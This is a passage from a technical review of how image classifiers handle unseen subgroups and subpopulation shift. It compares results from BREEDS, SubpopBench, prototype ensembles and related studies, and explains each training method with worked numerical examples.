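and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Santurkar and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and learned new weights w_k and constants b_k from labelled images of the target subclasses. If the backbone had discarded the necessary information, no choice of weights could bring it back.

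On Living-17, retraining raised the ResNet-18's target accuracy from 58.21% to 83.38%, recovering about three quarters of the accuracy lost between source and target. The ResNet-50 went from 58.22% to 85.96%, recovering about four fifths. The features therefore already contained most of the information needed to recognize the new subclasses. The remaining gap of six to nine points suggests that some of it was missing, or was in a form that a linear layer can't use.

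The last layer could go wrong by relying on ear shape, for example. Bloodhounds and Pekinese have drooping ears, while wolves, foxes and domestic cats have upright ones, so training on these animals could teach a network to give upright ears a negative weight for "dog". A papillon has large upright ears, so that weight would push the prediction towards "fox" or "cat". Nobody has measured whether the BREEDS networks make this mistake, but it illustrates how a missing subclass can leave a misleading correlation in the training data, as the missing landbirds over water do. Retraining on labelled papillons would correct the weight.

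After such retraining, papillons are no longer an unseen subclass. The 83% is an estimate of what a linear layer can achieve with the right labels. It does not mean that a better training method could have found the same weights from bloodhounds and Pekinese alone, since several sets of weights may fit those images equally well.

### Changing how the network trains

Santurkar and colleagues tried several existing methods for making networks more robust. Adversarial training alters the training images slightly in ways chosen to make the network fail. Another method repaints the images in different artistic styles, so that surface texture becomes a less reliable clue. They also added random noise to the images or erased parts of them. Because these methods can also lower source accuracy, they compared them by relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. For the standard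 ResNet-18 on Living-17, this is 58.21/92.01, or 63%. The methods changed relative accuracy by a few points at most.

This is not very surprising, because a network that ignores small pixel changes or artistic style has still seen only two kinds of dog. Relative accuracy can also rise when a method makes the network worse. A network scoring 80% on the source and 52% on the target would have a relative accuracy of 65%, yet it would recognize fewer of the new animals than the standard network.

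Mukherjee and colleagues gave the network more information about how the classes are related. A photograph of a bloodhound, for example, was labelled "mammal", "carnivore" and "dog", and the network had a separate output for each level. During training, an image counted towards the loss at one level only if the network had classified it correctly at the levels above. They reasoned that a network that had learned what carnivores have in common would rely less on the details of two breeds.

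On Living-17, this raised target accuracy from 57.02% to 60.53%. Branch-CNN, an older method that also trains on several levels of labels, reached 58.80%, so the new training rule itself added about 1.7 points. The improvement over standard training was similar on the two alternative target sets, at 3.1 and 2.6 points, but was only 0.9 points on Non-living-26 and 0.7 on Entity-30. On Non-living-26, the sampling of test photographs alone gives each score a standard error of about one point.

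Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how serious the mistakes were by counting the steps in the class tree between the predicted and true classes, with a correct answer counting as zero. On Living-17, the hierarchical network's average distance was about 11% lower than with standard training, mostly because it made 8% fewer mistakes. Its remaining mistakes were only about 3% closer to the true class, which is weak evidence that it had learned the structure of the tree.

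Zeng and colleagues also used the tree, adding a term to the training objective that encourages distances between classes in the network's features to match distances in the tree, so that dogs lie nearer to wolves than to crabs. They compared several ways of measuring the distance between two classes. The one that gave the highest accuracy on the target subclasses treats each class as a cloud of points and estimates how far one cloud would have to move to become the other. It improved target accuracy by 2.1 points on Living-17 and Non-living-26, 1.5 on Entity-30 and 1.1 on Entity-13. The gains are small but consistent, and nearly all of the drop remains.

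A larger change is to replace the classifier with a generative one, as in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. It learns what images of each class look like, instead of only what separates the classes. To classify a photograph, the model adds noise to it and measures how well it can predict that noise given the label "dog", then "ape", and so on. It picks the class with the lowest error. Because the model has to account for the whole image, it can't rely only on the one or two features that happen to separate the training classes.

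At equal source accuracy, these models were more accurate on the new subclasses than the networks of Santurkar and colleagues on both Living-17 and Entity-30, with a much larger advantage on Entity-30. This is the most promising result for a method that uses no images of the target subclasses and no extra labels, because it departs from the usual relation between source and target accuracy. The comparison is not quite even, because the generative models are much larger than the older networks and work on images compressed by an encoder pretrained on other data. On other datasets, making ordinary networks larger did not close the gap. Replacing the encoder with one fitted only to the training data raised accuracy at the new hospital in a tumour dataset from 90.8% to 93.8%, but lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. The paper has no such test for BREEDS, so part of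 the advantage there could come from the encoder.

### Adding unlabelled images of the new subclasses

The gains are much larger when the network can train on photographs of the new subclasses, even without labels. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) used contrastive pretraining on source and target images together, then trained the network on the labelled source images. In contrastive pretraining, the network sees two altered versions of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured ones, and learns to give them similar features while keeping the features of different photographs apart. The pretraining used only the ImageNet images in the task, except in one variant that added unlabelled images from related subclasses.

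The table compares these results with the earlier ones on Living-17. Each row has the baseline from its own study.

| Change to training | Study | Added information | Baseline target accuracy (%) | New target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-tree distances | Zeng and colleagues | Class tree | 46.31 | 48.37 |
| Hierarchical labels | Mukherjee and colleagues | Class tree | 57.02 | 60.53 |
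| Stronger image alterations | Shen and colleagues | None | 60.17 | 63.29 |
| Contrastive pretraining | Shen and colleagues | Unlabelled target images | 60.17 | 75.12 |
| Contrastive pretraining, more images | Shen and colleagues | Unlabelled target and related images | 60.17 | 82.00 |
| Retrained last layer | Santurkar and colleagues | Labelled target images | 58.21 | 83.38 |

Contrastive pretraining also uses the stronger image alterations, so a fairer estimate of the gain from unlabelled images is the 12-point rise from 63.29% to 75.12%. On Entity-30, the stronger alterations did not help, and contrastive pretraining raised accuracy from 52.68% to 62.03%. SENTRY, an established method for adapting to unlabelled images, did as well as contrastive pretraining on Living-17, with 75.53%, so the benefit doesn't depend on one particular algorithm.

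Shen and colleagues also checked whether photographs of old and new subclasses are connected in the way that theories of such methods require, which the earlier FixMatch experiment on Entity-30 had left open. They trained classifiers to tell apart altered photographs from two groups. A higher error rate means that the groups overlap more, and 50% means that the classifier can only guess. The error was 36.6% for source and target images of the same class, 21.4% for different classes on the same side of the split, and 19.6% when both class and side differed. New dogs therefore overlapped more with the training dogs than with other animals. The classifiers had few training images, which may make all three figures too high, but the order is what the theory predicts.

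To test whether this overlap matters, they then kept only the pretraining images that a classifier could most easily identify as source or target, which are the least likely to connect the two. Target accuracy was consistently lower than after pretraining on a random selection of the same size.

*Beyond Separability* (2022) compared two ways of building a classifier from the same pretrained features. After contrastive pretraining on source and target images of Living-17, an ordinary linear layer trained on the source labels reached 54.7% accuracy on the target, while the alternative reached 72.0%. On Entity-30, the alternative raised target accuracy from 46.4% to 65.1%. It used no target labels. It was also less accurate than the linear layer on the source, so a developer who chose between the two by their accuracy on familiar subclasses would have picked the one that did worse on the target.

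## Twenty training methods compared on twelve datasets

The BREEDS experiments test one kind of shift, so they can't show whether a method that does little for new subclasses would help with a different problem. For SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues ran 20 methods on 12 datasets with the same procedure, training more than 10,000 models. They concluded that existing methods help with spurious correlation and class imbalance, do little for attribute imbalance, and have made no progress on attribute generalization.

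In nine of the datasets, every group has training examples. Three of them consist of photographs: Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether the person in a portrait is blond, and the attribute is gender. In MetaShift, the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the attributes are the demographic groups that the comment mentions. In MultiNLI, the task is to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is negation, which is much more common in contradictions.

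The other four datasets are medical. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert are collections of chest X-rays. The model predicts whether the patient is free of disease, and the attributes are combinations of race and gender. In MIMICNotes, the model uses the notes on a patient's first 48 hours in hospital to predict death. CXRMultisite mixes X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients from the other.

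### Where the unseen groups come from

The 60 kinds of object and six settings in NICO++ make 360 possible pairs. From each pair, Yang and colleagues set aside 25 images for validation, which is used to choose among trained models, and 50 for testing, and used the rest for training. The smallest pairs therefore have no training images and are the unseen combinations, while the largest pair has 811. The validation set still contains images of the unseen pairs, which matters for any method that trains on validation data.

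ImageNetBG has nine broad classes from ImageNet, such as dogs, birds and fish. Its 183,006 training images are ordinary photographs. Each of its 4,050 test images puts the object from one photograph on the background of another, usually from a different class, such as a dog on the background of a fish photograph. The backgrounds come from photographs of the same nine classes, so the object and background are each familiar and only the pairing is odd. This makes the test closer to one of unseen combinations than of unseen values.

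Yang and colleagues trained the network from scratch for Living17, which tests unseen subclasses. They started from a pretrained ResNet-50 for the other image datasets and from BERT, a pretrained language model, for the text datasets. For MIMICNotes, they used only a small three-layer network.

### How the methods change training

The baseline among the 20 methods is ERM. Nine methods come from research on rare classes, and most of these weight such classes more heavily or sample them more often. Six, including group DRO, are designed for subgroups. Three (IRM, CORAL and MMD) try to learn features that behave alike in every group. The last method, Mixup, trains on blends of two examples and their labels.

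Group DRO keeps a weight q_g for each group. After each training step, it multiplies that weight by a factor that grows with the group's current loss ℓ_g, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η ℓ_g)

The constant η sets how fast the weights change, and its default in SubpopBench is 0.01. Suppose four groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.5. If these losses stayed constant for 100 steps, the weight of the worst group would rise from 25% to 56%. Training would then focus mostly on that group, which in practice would bring its loss down. A group with no examples has no loss to measure, so its weight does not rise.

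JTT ("just train twice") does not use group labels. It trains an ordinary ERM model for part of the usual time and lists the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model, counting each listed example several times (ten by default). If the first model relies on backgrounds, the list will contain many landbirds over water, and these will get more weight in the second round. But when the training data contain no landbirds over water, a model that labels every bird over water a waterbird can classify the whole training set correctly. The list is then empty, and the second round of training is the same as the first.

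Classifier retraining (CRT) keeps the backbone of a trained ERM network fixed and refits only the last layer, sampling training examples from each class equally often. ReWeightCRT weights the examples instead of resampling them. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) also refits only the last layer, but it uses validation data, balanced by group if group labels are available and by class otherwise.

### One procedure for every method

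Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the number of times JTT counts each error. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of these settings for each method on each dataset. They then took the combination that did best on the validation data, ran it again with three random seeds, and averaged the scores. Giving every method the same number of tries prevents a new method from looking good only because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

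They also varied whether the attributes were known for both the training and validation data, for the validation data only, or for neither. In the last case, methods that need groups use classes instead, so group DRO on Waterbirds has only two groups, landbirds and waterbirds. IRM, CORAL and MMD are excluded because they need group labels in training, which leaves 17 methods. Yang and colleagues treat the setting with no known attributes as the most realistic and base their main results on it.

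Choosing a model by its validation accuracy on the worst group requires group labels. When there were none, the study used accuracy on the worst class instead. Stopping each training run by worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points on average, compared with stopping at the point with the best test result. Stopping by overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points.

### Large gains on some datasets, small ones on the unseen groups

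The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when no group labels are available. For Living17 it gives average accuracy, as Yang and colleagues do in their summary of results. Their summary figures for MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite don't match the worst-group accuracies in their detailed results, so those two rows use the detailed results.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | DFR | CRT | Best of 17 |
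|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 76.3 | 89.0 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 69.6 | 74.1 |
| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 68.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 64.9 | 67.1 | 68.1 | 68.7 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 75.8 |
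| MIMICNotes | 24.2 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Living17 (average) | 27.7 | 31.1 | 28.3 | 26.3 | 31.1 | 33.1 |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 20 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CheXpert. The largest gains on ImageNetBG and NICO++ were 1.4 points, from CRT, and 3.0 points, from DFR, respectively. The NICO++ gain is doubtful because ERM's score on that dataset had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across the three seeds. Of the 16 alternatives to ERM, 14 did worse than ERM on NICO++.

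Living17 is an exception. ReWeightCRT averaged 33.1% accuracy against 27.7% for ERM, and eight of the alternatives beat ERM. On the worst of the 17 classes, accuracy was still only 9.3% for ReWeightCRT, compared with 5.7% for ERM.

The large gains came with losses on other metrics. On CheXpert, DFR's average accuracy was 79.1%, compared with 88.6% for ERM. Precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct, fell from 42% to 29% in the weaker class. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off across the benchmark and warn against judging a model by worst-group accuracy alone, especially in medicine.

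The table gives stronger support to the claim that these methods do little for unseen groups than to the claim that such groups are the hardest. Every group in CXRMultisite has at least 574 training images, yet ERM got everything in its worst group wrong. The best worst-group score on that dataset was 5.4%, from a method called LfF, but LfF's average accuracy was 9.9%, so it is useless as a classifier. On ImageNetBG, by contrast, ERM's lowest score was higher than on Waterbirds.

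Gains were also small on some datasets without unseen groups. Yang and colleagues classify attribute imbalance as the only shift in MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR, and every group in both datasets has more than 1,500 training examples. The best methods gained 0.4 points on MultiNLI and 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR, less than on any dataset with unseen groups.

### What group labels add

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with group labels for both training and validation data, this time choosing models by their test results to see how well each method could do at best. On CelebA, DFR reached 90.4%, up from 73.7% without the labels, while ERM reached 62.6%. On Waterbirds, DFR rose to 91.0%.

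On NICO++, the best method with group labels was CRT, which scored 43.3% against 37.6% for ERM. DFR scored 23.7% with the labels, down from 38.0% without them, probably because some of the 360 pairs are tiny and balancing by group leaves very few images per group to learn from. Its average accuracy also fell, from 82.7% to 75.6%, as expected with too little data to train the last layer.

ImageNetBG has no attribute labels, so only the choice of model changed here. ERM rose from 76.8% to 81.0%, and the best method, Mixup, reached 82.4%. Choosing a better ERM model therefore added 4.2 points, while changing the training method added 1.4 in either comparison. On NICO++, stopping by worst-class accuracy lowered results by an average of 5.3 points. A developer might gain more by choosing well among ordinary models than by switching to a special method, but choosing well here required the test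 results.

### Balancing the backbone and the last layer separately

Yang and colleagues trained the backbone and the last layer separately to find out which part of the network the methods improve. For each part, they compared ordinary training with two kinds of balancing: drawing examples equally often from each group, and weighting examples by the inverse of their group's size. Where a dataset had no attribute labels, they balanced classes instead of groups. They then averaged the results across datasets with the same dominant shift.

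| Dominant shift | Balanced backbone: change from ERM | Balanced last layer: change from ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer helps a great deal with spurious correlation and class imbalance, and balancing the backbone too adds nothing. An ERM backbone must therefore already contain features that a better last layer can use. This is why DFR and CRT, which leave the backbone unchanged, do so well on those datasets.

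Splitting P(y | x) into core-feature, attribute and class factors explains most of this pattern. Balancing the groups removes a spurious correlation. In the earlier bird example, weighting the four groups equally lowers the attribute factor for waterbirds over water from 1.8 to 1.

In the training set with 500 landbirds on land, none over water, and 250 waterbirds in each setting, balancing gives each of the three existing groups a third of the weight. Suppose again that a bird over water is too far away to identify. Before balancing, the attribute factor for "waterbird" is 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the class probability is 0.5, so the probability that the bird is a waterbird is 2 × 0.5 = 1. After balancing, the attribute factor is 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5 and the class probability is 2/3, so the probability is still 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. It doesn't change because reweighting the existing images cannot add a landbird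 over water.

Class imbalance is the easiest problem for balancing to correct, because balancing acts directly on the classes. In CheXpert, the rarer class makes up about a tenth of the training data, so an ordinary model tends to predict the common class too often. Refitting the last layer with equal weights for the two classes corrects this.

For attribute imbalance, the last layer may have no such bias to correct. If water is equally rare behind both kinds of bird, the attribute factor is already 1. More training on the rare images could still improve the backbone's features. That would fit the gain of 1.1, though such a small gain is weak evidence for this explanation.

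DFR reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, which is surprising because without group labels it balances only the classes, and that should not remove a link between class and background. However, DFR refits its last layer on the validation images, where the correlation is absent because Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on land and half over water. CRT refits the last layer on the training images, where the correlation is still present, and it reached 76.3%. Much of DFR's success on Waterbirds therefore comes from about 1,200 validation images with balanced backgrounds, and someone who faces an unseen group usually has no such images.

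### Methods that reduce to standard training

The lack of progress on ImageNetBG and Living17 has a simpler reason. Without attribute labels, a method can balance only the classes, and these are already equal in size, with 20,334 training images per class in ImageNetBG and 2,340 in Living17. ReWeight, which weights examples by the inverse of their class's size, therefore gives every example the same weight, which makes it equivalent to ERM. Its scores match ERM's to the last digit on both datasets, as do those of two related methods, SqrtReWeight and CBLoss. LISA, which blends images within and across groups, has the same scores as Mixup throughout. The 16 alternatives to ERM therefore amount to only 12 distinct methods on these datasets.

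The same point applies to the −0.4 for attribute generalization in the table above. It is an average over three datasets, and on two of them balanced training has the same objective as ordinary training. This is weak evidence about methods that do something other than balance.

ReSample's result on Living17 also gives an idea of how much scores vary by chance. ReSample draws each class equally often, which doesn't change the training objective when the classes are already the same size, as they are in Living17. It still scored 31.4%, 3.7 points above ERM. The random search may have found better settings for ReSample, or the difference may be luck. Either way, ReWeightCRT's 5.4-point gain looks less impressive in comparison. That gain persisted when Yang and colleagues chose models by test results, with ReWeightCRT scoring 33.7% and ERM 28.2%. Balancing can't be the cause, so the extra training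 of the last layer is a more likely explanation.

Yang and colleagues take their results as evidence that the features of an ERM backbone are good enough only for certain shifts. Their experiment does not establish this for unseen subclasses. In the BREEDS experiments, refitting the last layer on labelled images of the new animals recovered most of the lost accuracy without changing the backbone. Balancing the familiar images gives the last layer no information about the new animals, so its failure does not show that the backbone lacks the features needed to classify them.

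### An ensemble of prototypes

The most notable improvement on these datasets since 2023 comes from a method that does more than balance. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, start with ERM, keep the backbone fixed and replace the last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each small classifier has one prototype p_k for every class k, a point in the space of the backbone's features φ(x). The closer an image lies to a prototype, the more probable that class:

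P(y | x) = exp(−D(φ(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(φ(x), p_k))

To compute D, the method scales the two points to length one and multiplies the distance between them by a learned constant. If an image has D = 1 to the landbird prototype and D = 3 to the waterbird prototype, the classifier gives "landbird" a probability of 88%. The ensemble averages these probabilities over the 15 classifiers and picks the class with the highest average.

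Fifteen copies of one classifier would be no better than one, so To and colleagues make the fifteen classifiers differ in two ways. First, they train each classifier on its own random, class-balanced sample of the validation data. Second, they train the classifiers one after another and penalize any new prototype that points in a similar or opposite direction to earlier prototypes of the same class. The penalty for each pair of prototypes is proportional to the absolute value of their inner product, which is zero when the two are at right angles.

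Ideally, the classifiers rely on different features, such as the beak, the colour or the background, and some of these features still work for a group on which the original last layer fails. Suppose that, for an image of a landbird over water, three classifiers estimate the probability of a landbird as 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.57, so the ensemble is right. If two of the three had relied on the water, the probabilities might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The average would then be 0.33, and the ensemble would be wrong. Diversity helps only if enough of the classifiers use a feature that also works for the new group, and the method does not ensure this. To and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal explanation of why the method improves worst-group accuracy.

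They tested it on nine of the SubpopBench datasets, with two versions of the backbone. One follows the original ERM training. The other is trained for longer, with random cropping, resizing and flipping to make the images more varied. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent without group labels, with Waterbirds for comparison. For ImageNetBG and Living17, the groups are the classes.

| Dataset | Original ERM | Original ERM with ensemble | Longer ERM | Longer ERM with ensemble |
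|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 87.9 | 86.4 | 88.1 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Living17 | 48.0 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 63.0 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 91.0 | 77.9 | 94.1 |

To and colleagues report an average of 73.9% over the nine datasets, compared with 57.7% for ERM. Some of that difference comes from the longer training. When both methods are trained for longer, the ensemble scores 7.9 points higher than ERM over all nine datasets, and 9.4 points higher over ImageNetBG, NICO++ and Living17, based on the scores in their main table. The gain on each of these three datasets has a different explanation, though together they appear to contradict the finding that nothing helps with unseen groups.

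On ImageNetBG, longer training on more varied images raised the plain ERM baseline to 86.4%, about eight points above the best of the 17 methods in SubpopBench. The ensemble then added 1.7 points, compared with 11 points on the original backbone. Either change leads to about 88%, and combining them adds little. The small gains in SubpopBench therefore did not mean that accuracy on ImageNetBG had reached a limit. Cropping and flipping, which are ordinary techniques unrelated to subgroups, improved accuracy on swapped backgrounds more than any of the specialized methods did.

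The gain on NICO++ is larger, but it is weak evidence about unseen combinations because the ensemble trains on validation data, which include up to 25 labelled images of each pair missing from the training set. DFR is the fairer comparison because it also uses validation data, to refit its last layer. On the original backbone, DFR scored 38.0% on NICO++ and 74.4% on ImageNetBG, while the ensemble scored 50.0% and 87.9%, so the ensemble makes much better use of the same extra images. The prototypes seem to matter, since an ensemble of ordinary linear classifiers got every image in the worst NICO++ group wrong.

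The Living17 scores are not comparable with those in SubpopBench. To and colleagues report using a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and mention no exception for this dataset. If it was pretrained on ImageNet, it had already learned from labelled photographs of the supposedly new animals. Their results suggest that it had, since the ensemble's average accuracy on Living17 was 87%. The networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained from scratch reached 58%, and no more than 86% even when the last layer was refitted on labelled images of the new animals.

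With that reservation, the ensemble did better on the worst Living17 class than other ways of combining classifiers on the same features. It scored 63%, compared with 47% for a vote among three standard classifiers, 36% for a method that learns how to combine their answers, and 34% for a set of decision trees trained on different samples. The ensemble's score depends on a setting that controls how sharply the probabilities change with distance. Across the four values that To and colleagues tried, the worst-class score ranged from 55.3% to 63.0%, while overall accuracy stayed close to 87%. At the low end, the ensemble is only two points ahead of the longer ERM training without it. Each class has 100 test images, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about five points.

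### A method from 2026

*ProME* also uses prototypes, but does so while training the backbone. It averages the features of each class, then computes a margin for each training image: how much closer the image is to its own class's average than to the nearest other class's average. Images with a small margin tend to be those where a shortcut, such as the background, points to the wrong class. The method splits the training set at the median margin and penalizes the network if the best mapping from features to classes differs between the halves. It saves several versions of the backbone during training. Afterward, it refits a last layer for each version on validation data with group labels and keeps the combination with the best worst-group accuracy.

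*ProME* reports an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The experiments cover Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and a set of coloured digits, but not NICO++, ImageNetBG or Living17. There is little reason to expect the same gain on an unseen combination, because both halves consist of training images. If the training set has no landbirds over water, water appears only with waterbirds in each half.

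## Other studies that test each kind of shift separately

SubpopBench uses a different dataset for almost every shift, so a low score on NICO++ may be due as much to its 60 kinds of object as to its missing groups. Wiles and colleagues avoided this problem in 2021 by making three kinds of shift from the same images. The simplest of their six datasets, dSprites, contains drawings whose class is their shape (square, ellipse or heart) and whose attribute is their colour (red, green or blue). The test set contains every shape in every colour equally often, and only the training set changes from one shift to another.

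To create a spurious correlation, Wiles and colleagues pair each shape with one colour in the training set, then add N images in which shape and colour are unrelated. They require N to be at least 1, because otherwise there would be no way to tell from the data whether the labels refer to shapes or colours. For low-data drift, they keep all the red and green images but only N blue ones. Unseen data shift is the same with N = 0, so blue shapes appear only in the test set.

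Three of the other datasets work in much the same way, though they withhold more.

| Dataset | Class | Attribute | Values in training | Unseen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawn shape | Colour | 2 | 1 |
| MPI3D | Object on a robot arm | Colour | 2 | 4 |
| Shapes3D | Shape in a simulated room | Colour | 2 | 8 |
| SmallNORB | Kind of toy | Camera angle | 4 | 14 |

In Camelyon17, the model detects tumour cells in tissue images from new hospitals. In iWildCam, it identifies animals at new camera locations.

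### What helped with unseen values in 2021

Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods. Five are network designs, five alter the training images (data augmentation), five try to learn features that don't depend on the attribute, two adjust the model to difficult examples or particular groups, and two learn general features before training on the task. Group labels were available in training, and the baseline already sampled rare groups more often.

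For unseen values, they ranked the methods on each dataset. Pretraining on ImageNet and the standard ImageNet augmentation, which crops images at random and varies their colours, most consistently ranked highest. DANN also did well. It trains a second network to predict the attribute from the features, and trains the backbone to make those predictions fail. The rankings don't show how large the gains are, and they varied between datasets. Pretraining was best on the four datasets in the table, but augmentation or DANN came first on Camelyon17, and two other network designs came first on iWildCam.

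The choice of augmentation mattered a great deal. Wiles and colleagues individually tested the operations in RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen alterations. Inverting the colours improved accuracy on dSprites and Shapes3D but lowered it on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. Changing the colour strength helped on most datasets but hurt on Camelyon17. The researchers concluded that an augmentation helps when it imitates a real attribute of the data, but may otherwise waste some of the network's capacity.

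One method used the training data to train a network that converts an image from one attribute value to another. It was the most consistent method under spurious correlation, but its gains on unseen values were smaller than those from pretraining. This is to be expected, because the network can turn a red heart green, producing a rare combination, but it cannot learn to produce blue without blue examples.

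Wiles and colleagues also swapped the roles of shape and colour. When models had to predict colour and some shapes were missing from training, every method was almost perfect on the new shapes. Colour looks the same on any shape and is easy for a network to detect. Generalizing to an unseen value can therefore be difficult or trivial on the same images, depending on which property the model has to predict.

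When this study appeared, many researchers doubted that any method for new domains could beat well-tuned standard training. The study gave them a reason to look at augmentation and pretraining instead. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training* (2022) then tested the two together in fine-tuning. It found that standard training with augmentation is a strong baseline if the pretrained model suits the task, while group DRO remained competitive on spurious correlation. A somewhat larger study reused the earlier study's definitions in 2025.

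### Two shifts in the same training set

Jeon and colleagues studied what happens when the shifts occur together, testing 26 algorithms and training more than 100,000 models. Five of their eight datasets have labelled attributes that they could control: dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA (portraits) and DeepFashion (clothing photographs). For each of these, they chose one class and three attributes, and applied the three shifts singly and in every combination. This gives 33 training sets per dataset, or 165 pairs of training and test data. The other three pairs come from iWildCam, Camelyon17 and fMoW (satellite images from different regions and years).

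Jeon and colleagues combine a spurious correlation with an unseen value by applying them to different attributes. In the dSprites example, the training squares are red, the ellipses yellow and the hearts blue, while all the backgrounds are orange or green. As in their other spurious correlations, 1% of the training images break the rule linking shape and colour, so about 11 of the 1,091 images cover the six mismatched pairs. The test set has every combination of shape and colour, and a third of its backgrounds are purple.

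More shifts generally meant lower accuracy, but adding an unseen value to a spurious correlation caused almost no further loss. This is probably because a network that identifies squares by their red colour makes little use of the background, so a purple background does little extra harm. The combination was still clearly worse than an unseen value alone.

### Which shift is hardest on the same data

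A fair comparison between shifts needs training sets of equal size, and most of the controlled datasets don't provide them. SmallNORB, for example, has 127 training images for a spurious correlation and 500 for an unseen value. Jeon and colleagues therefore based their comparison mainly on dSprites and CelebA, where the sizes are nearly equal. Spurious correlation was the hardest shift on average across the methods, followed by unseen values and then low-data drift. It was even harder than low-data drift and an unseen value combined.

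This contradicts the claim that unseen groups are the hardest case, at least when "unseen" means a new attribute value. However, some of the difference arises because Jeon and colleagues measure average accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of every combination, which limits how much each shift can lower the score.

| | dSprites | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, spurious correlation | 1,091 | 227 |
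| Training images, unseen value | 1,080 | 224 |
| Accuracy if the model relies only on the correlated attribute | 33% | 50% |
| Accuracy if the model guesses whenever the value is unseen | 78% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the model is wrong whenever the value is unseen | 67% | 50% |

The percentages are calculated from the composition of the test sets, not measured, and the last two rows assume that the model makes no other mistakes. On dSprites, a third of the test images have the unseen value, so a model that gets all of them wrong still scores 67%. A model that relies on the correlated colour gets two thirds of the test images wrong.

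Worst-group accuracy would remove this advantage, though it might not change the order. The colour-reliant model gets every red heart wrong, while a model that guesses the shape of an object with an unseen colour is still right a third of the time. The comparison also depends on the strength of the correlation, which holds for 99% of the images in these training sets and 95% for each kind of bird in Waterbirds. A weaker correlation might well do less harm than an unseen value, and Wiles and colleagues vary N partly for this reason. The difficulty of "spurious correlation" or of "unseen values" in general therefore can't be reduced to a single number.

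The categories also don't match those of Yang and colleagues exactly.

| SubpopBench shift | Nearest category in the two studies | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Spurious correlation | Jeon and colleagues use a correlation of 99% |
| Attribute imbalance | Low-data drift | Almost the same |
| Class imbalance | None in the controlled datasets | In iWildCam, some animals are rare |
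| Attribute generalization: unseen value | Unseen data shift | At least two values should occur in training |
| Attribute generalization: unseen combination | Spurious correlation | Mismatched pairs are rare, not absent |
| Attribute generalization: unseen subclass | None | BREEDS tests this |

CelebA does not meet the condition that two values of an attribute remain in training, because Jeon and colleagues give each attribute only two values. If one is removed, the model sees, for example, only smiling faces in training, and nothing in the data shows that a smile is irrelevant to the class.

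Of the shifts these studies tested, spurious correlation was the hardest, and it is also the closest to an unseen combination. Without the 11 mismatched dSprites images, every mismatched pair would be an unseen combination, and shape and colour would be perfectly correlated. Removing a single combination, such as landbirds over water, is a milder change but still leaves a correlation. The finding that unseen values are easier than spurious correlations is therefore consistent with the earlier argument that models given standard training may handle new combinations less well than new values. It doesn't imply that unseen combinations are easy, and neither study compares them directly with unseen values.

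### Augmentation compared with specialized methods

The table below gives the average accuracy (%) of each family of methods in Jeon and colleagues' study. The figures for the controlled datasets cover all the shifts, not only unseen values. The pretrained networks start from ImageNet weights.

| Methods | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
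|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 60.1 | 82.6 | 52.6 | 67.8 |
| Simple augmentation | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| Removing spurious features | 64.7 | 77.8 | 47.9 | 61.5 |
| Protecting the worst groups | 61.6 | 78.5 | 44.3 | 63.3 |
| Generalizing from one domain | 63.2 | 80.7 | 53.4 | 67.8 |
| Learning stable features | 60.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 63.9 |

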